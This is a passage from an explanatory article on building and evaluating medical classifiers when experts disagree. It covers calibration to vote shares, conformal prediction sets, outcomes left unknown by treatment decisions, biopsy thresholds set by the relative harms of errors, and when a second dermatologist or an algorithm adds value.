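The correction worked as designed, but the researchers had fitted it to majority labels, which were the wrong target. Every ambiguous case had the same majority label, so higher confidence always scored better. On four larger datasets, including two medical ones with simulated annotators, the best method fitted to vote shares had a calibration error 55% to 87% lower than temperature scaling fitted to majority labels. Using one randomly chosen vote per case worked about as well as using the full vote shares, so a clinic might not need a panel for every case to make this correction.

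A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to show which cases clinicians disagree about. Suppose 90% of dermatologists would call each mole in the first half of a set melanoma, and 50% would say the same of each mole in the second half. A classifier that outputs 0.7 for every mole is perfectly calibrated against their votes, even though they disagree much more about the second half. Developers should therefore report both calibration and a measure that compares the output with the votes on each case, such as cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

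### Prediction sets

A classifier can also output a set of diagnoses, such as "melanoma or hemangioma", that should include the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets. To get 90% coverage from 99 labeled cases, the developer records the probability the classifier gave to each case's label and finds the tenth lowest. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with at least that probability. If new patients are like the labeled ones, the set will include the patient's label at least 90% of the time on average, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

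The guarantee applies to the kind of label the developer used. If dermatologists split 70–30 on a type of mole and the set contains only the majority diagnosis, the set covers the majority label every time but a random dermatologist's diagnosis only 70% of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured this shortfall on the dermatology data in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. Sets fitted to majority labels for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when tested against the experts' opinions.

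One proposed method is to draw each case's label at random from the experts' combined opinions instead of taking the majority vote. If those opinions put hemangioma at 33% and melanoma at 27%, the developer has a 33% chance of recording hemangioma for that case and a 27% chance of recording melanoma.

With one draw per case, the usual guarantee holds, but results from a small set of cases can differ considerably from one round of draws to the next. Ten draws per case make the results steadier but weaken the guarantee, because the usual proof requires the new patient to be interchangeable with the labeled cases. That is no longer true when each labeled case appears ten times. A developer who asks for 90% coverage can then prove only 80%, although coverage stayed close to the target in the researchers' tests. A more complicated version restores nearly the full guarantee by setting aside some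 cases for a second correction.

Coverage is averaged over patients, so a set can still omit a plausible diagnosis in a particular ambiguous case. It is also measured against the diagnoses experts would give. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee coverage of the true disease, because they never observe it. If most dermatologists mistake a certain cancer for a benign growth, the sets can leave out that cancer and still meet the coverage target.

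### When nobody can know the label

In some datasets, the correct label is missing because of a treatment decision. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients who had been in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors continued life support for 1,026 of them, so the researchers knew whether each of these patients had recovered. The other 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered if it had continued.

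Developers can leave these patients out, which assumes that the remaining patients are representative after some statistical correction. They can assume that the doctors' decisions were right and record "no recovery", but a classifier may then learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes. Or they can ask experts, but then they have to decide how to combine conflicting answers. The researchers compared ten methods, some of which used assessments from an international panel of 38 specialists.

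The ten resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known but made very different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. For 19.6% of the latter in the test set, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. Some wide gaps are inevitable when comparing the highest and lowest of ten predictions, but a gap like this could affect a decision to withdraw life support.

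Equal scores on cases with known labels don't show that models are equally safe on the rest. A similar problem can arise when a developer tests melanoma classifiers only on moles that doctors chose to biopsy, or only on cases where observers agreed. The developer can at least compare the models' predictions on the excluded cases. If the predictions differ widely, the choice between the models rests on assumptions that the developer hasn't tested. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer suggest that developers should sometimes predict something else that is observable and useful to doctors.

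### The biopsy threshold

Even a perfectly known probability doesn't tell a doctor what to do. That also depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that a mole is cancerous, M the harm of leaving a cancer in place, and B the harm of a needless biopsy. The expected harm is pM without a biopsy and (1 − p)B with one. A biopsy is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + M)

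If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctor should take a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a mole with a 0.3 probability of cancer, the expected harm is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 without a biopsy and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with one, so the doctor should take a biopsy. If three of ten dermatologists had called this mole melanoma, the majority label would still be "benign".

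Accuracy is a poor guide to this decision because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Among 100 such moles, a program that calls them all benign is right 70 times, but it misses 30 cancers, for a total harm of 30 × 9 = 270. A program that recommends a biopsy for all of them is right only 30 times, but its total harm is 70.

Training on majority labels can also change the decision, because majority voting pushes probabilities away from one half. If each dermatologist has a 0.3 chance of calling a certain kind of mole melanoma, and the probability that such a mole is cancerous is also 0.3, a classifier trained on vote shares learns to output 0.3, which is above the threshold. A classifier trained on the majority labels of eleven-person panels learns to output 0.08, which is below it.

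The nine-to-one ratio is a value judgment, and patients may reasonably differ on it. Someone who considers a missed cancer only four times as bad as a false positive has a threshold of 0.2. A classifier is therefore more useful if it gives a probability rather than a recommendation based on one fixed threshold.

### From vote share to probability of disease

The p in this calculation is the probability of cancer, and a vote share can be very different from it. Suppose every dermatologist believes that a mole has a 15% chance of being melanoma. If the developer asks for the most likely diagnosis, they will all say "benign" and the vote share for melanoma will be 0. If the developer asks whether they would treat the mole as a suspected melanoma, and they all use a threshold of 0.1, they will all say yes and the vote share will be 1. A doctor who used the first figure would skip a biopsy that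 the patient should have. The second figure already includes the dermatologists' caution, so a doctor who compares it with the 0.1 threshold counts the harm of a missed cancer twice.

To connect votes to disease, the developer can collect data on moles that have both votes and a later result from a biopsy or several years of observation, and calculate the share that were cancerous at each vote level. If 15 of 50 moles with a vote share near 0.3 turn out to be cancerous, the estimated cancer risk is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The whole interval is above 10%, so even this small sample supports a biopsy. With more data, the developer can fit a smooth curve or train a classifier directly on the results, using the votes as extra information.

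The connection between vote share and the probability of cancer may not hold in another clinic. Suppose melanomas make up 10% of the moles in the first clinic but 1% in a screening program. If cancerous and benign moles each look the same in both places, the odds of cancer for a given vote share fall by a factor of 11. A probability of 0.3 becomes about 0.04, which is below the threshold.

Developers can adjust a classifier with data from a new clinic. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, researchers used 20% of the cases from Stanford to recalibrate a skin classifier developed on other patients. The reference diagnoses came from a panel of dermatologists, and recalibrating with such diagnoses brings the output closer to what a panel would say. A developer who wants the probability of disease needs biopsy or follow-up results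 instead.

Those results also have problems. Doctors mostly biopsy suspicious moles, so the developer also has to follow up patients whose moles had a vote share near 0. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, all eight expert pathologists gave the same diagnosis in only 53.5% of the 792 cases, and the panel disagreed with the local pathologist in 14.9%. For endometriosis, Deslandes and colleagues note that imaging, surgical reports and tissue examination often conflict. A developer can record this doubt as a probability, or use an outcome that matters more directly to the patient, such as whether the disease spreads.

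### When to ask for a second opinion

Some developers would refer patients whenever a program predicts that doctors will disagree. But a second opinion helps with the biopsy decision only if it could change it. Suppose a second dermatologist recognizes 90% of melanomas and 80% of benign moles, and that this accuracy is the same for every level of risk. Using the same harms as before, with one needless biopsy as the unit, the results are:

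| Probability of cancer before referral | Best choice without referral | Expected harm without referral | Expected harm with referral | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No biopsy | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Either | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | Biopsy | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | Biopsy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If a mole has a 60% chance of being cancerous, a second dermatologist calling it benign lowers that only to 16%. This is still above the treatment threshold of 10%, so the patient needs a biopsy either way. If the chance is 2%, even a second opinion of melanoma raises it only to 8%, which is below the threshold. Referral helps most near the threshold, not near an even split, so a program that refers the cases with the most disagreement could send the wrong patients. The benefit also has to outweigh the drawbacks of referral, including any harm from the delay.

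The benefit depends on what the second clinician can add. If the second dermatologist recognized only 70% of melanomas, a "benign" answer would lower the probability of melanoma from 0.3 to just 0.14, and the biopsy would still go ahead. Accuracy may well be this low if the second dermatologist sees the same inconclusive photograph. Examining the patient in person or using a better scan can provide evidence missing from the photograph. But if the vote split because some observers overlooked something visible, a more skilled reader may be enough.

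A classifier can also provide the second opinion. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an algorithm with dermatologists who rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of melanomas and of other lesions recognized correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Dermatologist's confidence | Dermatologists | Algorithm |
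|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.508 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.899 | 0.820 |

When the dermatologists were least confident, they did little better than chance and the algorithm did much better, but they outperformed it when they were most confident. The 95% confidence intervals at the lowest confidence level are wide and overlap (0.36 to 0.69 for the dermatologists and 0.61 to 0.90 for the algorithm), but the algorithm also did better at levels 2 and 3. Its confidence had little correlation with the dermatologists', which suggests that different lesions were often difficult for the algorithm and for the dermatologists. An unsure dermatologist may therefore gain more from the algorithm than a confident one, who should be slower to abandon a diagnosis that differs from the algorithm's.
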